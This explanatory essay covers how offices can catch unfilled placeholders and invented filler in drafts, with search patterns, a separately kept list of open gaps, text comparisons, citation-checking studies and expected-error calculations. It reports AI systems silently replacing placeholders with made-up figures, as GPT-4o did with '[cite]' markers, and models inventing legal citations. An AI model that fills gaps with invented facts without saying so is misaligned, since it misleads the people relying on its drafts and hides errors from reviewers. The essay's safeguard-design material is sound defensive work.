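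Neither block guarantees that anyone supplied the missing fact. DoctorNow lets users delete the asterisks without typing anything, and so does the record system described in FHCP's *Community User SmartTools*, a guide for medical offices. Deleting them is right when a field doesn't apply to the patient. But if a doctor deletes the marker from "Allergies: `***`", the remaining line could mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. A template could avoid this by offering "not asked" as an option.

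### A simple check for placeholders

Any office could build a similar check for its reports:

1. Agree on one form for every placeholder, such as [GAP-01: CHURN RATE, Q3]. The fixed prefix makes it easy to search for, and the number distinguishes it from the other gaps.
2. Search the finished file for "[GAP-", including its chart labels, speaker notes and page footers.
3. Refuse to export or send the file while the search finds anything.
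4. Show the user a list of what remains and who has to supply each item.

Google Docs has ready-made placeholders that could be used for some of this. Aerts's *Placeholder Chips in Google Docs* lists chips for people, dates, files, events and places. None of them suits a missing churn rate, so an office would still need its own placeholder for figures.

The prefix matters because people use brackets for many other purposes. This table compares three possible searches:

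| Text in the document | Any square bracket | Brackets with no lower-case letters inside | "[GAP-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [GAP-01: CHURN RATE, Q3] | Found | Found | Found |
| [CHURN RATE, Q3] | Found | Found | Missed |
| [Update this] | Found | Missed | Missed |
| XX% | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "[T]he parties' dispute" | False alarm | False alarm | Ignored |
| [The supplier must hold insurance], an optional clause | False alarm | Ignored | Ignored |
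| `[our prices](prices.html)`, a link in Markdown | False alarm | Ignored | Ignored |

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton paper about automatic checking, contains two of these examples. It reprints a line from a legal brief in which "[T]he" shows that the brief's author capitalized the "t". The paper's own error analysis still contains the note "[Update this]", followed by an author's initials. Only the broadest search would have caught that note.

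A search for one agreed placeholder format raises few false alarms but works only if everyone uses that format. An office could block export if a document contains "[GAP-" and only show a warning for other brackets. If bracketed edits in quotations, such as "[T]he", also blocked export, people would soon learn to override the check.

### When a later AI pass fills the gaps

More seriously, the search can't detect a placeholder that has been replaced with an invented value. If the manager asks an AI system to make the customer report flow better, the system may replace [GAP-01: CHURN RATE, Q3] with 4.2%, much as GPT-4o replaced the "[cite]" markers in Jeff Hancock's notes, and the file will then export normally.

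A separate list of open gaps can reveal the change. The office keeps the list outside the document, where the AI system can't edit it, and a person closes an entry only after recording the fact and its source. After each AI pass, a short program compares the list with the placeholders still in the text. *In this made-up example*, the pass has caused two problems:

| Gap | Entry on the list | In the draft after the AI pass | What the comparison shows |
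|---|---|---|---|
| 01: Churn rate, Q3 | Open | No placeholder | Something replaced it without a source |
| 02: Churn rate, Q2 | Closed: 4.0%, billing system | No placeholder | As expected |
| 03: Quote from customer | Open | Placeholder present | Still to do |
| 04: New customers, Q3 | Closed: 310, sales records | Placeholder present | A fact that someone supplied has gone |

The problem with gap 04 can arise when a system rewrites the document from its original inputs. Microsoft's *Troubleshooting DAX Copilot for Epic* warns doctors that if they add a recording to an AI-drafted note, the new version will leave out their manual edits, and they will have to copy them from the old one.

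The rule behind the table is that the placeholders in the draft should exactly match the open entries on the list. Counting them isn't enough, because if the AI system fills one gap and creates another, the total stays at four but the placeholders no longer match the list.

Checking the list of placeholders won't catch details invented where there was never a placeholder. For example, an AI pass might add "our best result in two years" to a sentence or change a figure that a person supplied. To catch such changes, the office has to compare the full text before and after the pass, paying most attention to numbers, names and quotations.

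Software can compare two versions of a document. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020) used it to track every word that changed when senior staff corrected 78,625 radiology reports by trainees. The average report changed by only about four words, but the words that changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". A reader could easily miss a change from "left" to "right" in a smoothly rewritten page, but a software comparison would highlight it.

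### Checking every claim

Invented filler has no marker to search for, so if 12 of a report's 60 factual details are invented, a reviewer has to check all 60 to find them.

A program can find some errors without any outside source. *RadCLARE* describes one that checks radiology reports for errors of meaning, which appeared in 4.19% of finished reports before the program was introduced and 0.85% afterwards. But such checks can miss invented details that are consistent with each other. If the customer report gives a loss of 210 out of 5,000 customers and a churn rate of 4.2%, the arithmetic is correct even if all three numbers are made up.

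Legal citations are easier to check, because courts publish their decisions and a program can look them up. To measure how often models invent citations, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. Around 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake, meaning that the case didn't exist or that its name didn't match its reference number. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a checker has more to look up.

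The team then tested whether AI could find bad citations. They took passages from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added some statements by AI models about what cases had decided. Some errors were fake cases, while others were wrong page numbers, altered quotations or false accounts of a ruling. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. From the published results, it's possible to estimate how many false alarms each system would raise in a set of documents with 100 errors:

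| Checker | Errors it would catch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58 | About 100 |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84 | About 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | About 20 |

None of these tools could replace a human check. The GPT-5 agent missed 16 of every 100 errors, and a reviewer would have to check more than 200 warnings to find the other 84. Claude Code wasted much less of the reviewer's time but missed more than a third of the errors. The ratio of false alarms to real errors would probably be worse in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error and the share should be lower in most real documents.

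Access to sources limited the results as much as the models' ability did. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose a nonexistent case or a mismatched name, but detecting the other errors requires the text of the opinion. Official page numbers are often available only from Westlaw and LexisNexis, which charge for access. The GPT-5 agent caught just 52.8% of wrong page references. Canada has a free national database of court decisions, but it doesn't allow automated access.

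Missing records can also make a real citation look invented. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, labeled 65.9% of them fake, and GPT-5 labeled 25% fake. Newer models may search more persistently, but they still can't read an opinion behind a paywall.

Checking is also slow. The GPT-5 agent took an average of 15 steps per passage, although a typical passage had only two citations, and it reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of passages. The longest brief the team collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at that rate could take thousands of steps. Checking has some benefit even for text written without AI, because the agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs.

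A checker needs the company's billing records to verify a private figure such as the churn rate. If the drafting system had been able to read those records, it could have used the true rate.

### Twelve missing facts

Suppose a report has 12 missing facts, and a placeholder has a 2% chance of surviving review while an invented detail has a 30% chance. On average, 3.6 invented details would survive if all the gaps were filled that way, compared with 0.24 placeholders if they were all marked instead. Both percentages are assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured the first, and the second is generous to reviewers, since the doctors in the messaging experiment missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

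With *n* missing facts and a survival chance of *p* for each:

expected escapes = *np*

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The report with 12 placeholders would have an average of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 escapes and a 21.5% chance of at least one. The report with 12 invented details would have an average of 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 escapes and a 98.6% chance of at least one. Even a report with a single invented detail, at 30%, would be more likely to have an escape than one with 12 placeholders.

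The second formula assumes that each item survives independently of the others, which is often untrue. If 2% of managers send the draft unread and the rest fill every gap, the average is still 0.24 escapes per report, but only 2% of reports have any escapes, and those have all 12.

Since filler would escape 15 times as often under these assumptions, placeholders would be the worse choice only if each leftover one did more than 15 times as much harm as an invented detail. The break-even point changes with the assumptions:

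| Assumed situation | Placeholder survives | Invented detail survives | Expected escapes, placeholders and filler | Placeholders do more total harm if each is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 2% | 30% | 0.24 and 3.6 | 15 |
| Reviewers miss inventions as often as the doctors did | 2% | Two-thirds | 0.24 and 8 | 33 |
| Of every 100 users, 30 send the draft unread, 50 read it once and 20 check every fact | 30% | 80% | 3.6 and 9.6 | 2.7 |
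| Nobody reviews the report | 100% | 100% | 12 and 12 | 1 |
| A fact-checker verifies nearly every detail | 2% | 1% | 0.24 and 0.12 | 0.5 |

Filler would go unnoticed less often than placeholders only in the last case, which is hard to believe because someone who looks up every figure would also notice a bracket. Without any review, the choice depends entirely on which would do more harm. Filler might well have harmed the Columbus Dispatch less than its leftover mascot placeholders did, but an invented date of entry in an asylum application could do far more damage than a visible gap.

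Sometimes one escape does as much damage as twelve. For example, a judge may disregard a whole declaration because of two fake references. The chance of at least one escape then matters more than the average number. Under the starting assumptions, that chance is about 4.6 times as high with filler as with placeholders. Placeholders would therefore be the worse choice if a report with a leftover placeholder did more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a report with an invention.

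The largest risk to a draft with placeholders may be a later AI pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system silently fills all 12 gaps before the review. After review, the average report would have 0.22 leftover placeholders and 0.36 invented details. If the chance of a silent fill is above about 6%, more inventions than placeholders get through, even though the original draft contained no inventions. An export block can't prevent this because no placeholders remain for it to find, but a comparison with the list of open gaps would show that all 12 placeholders are gone.
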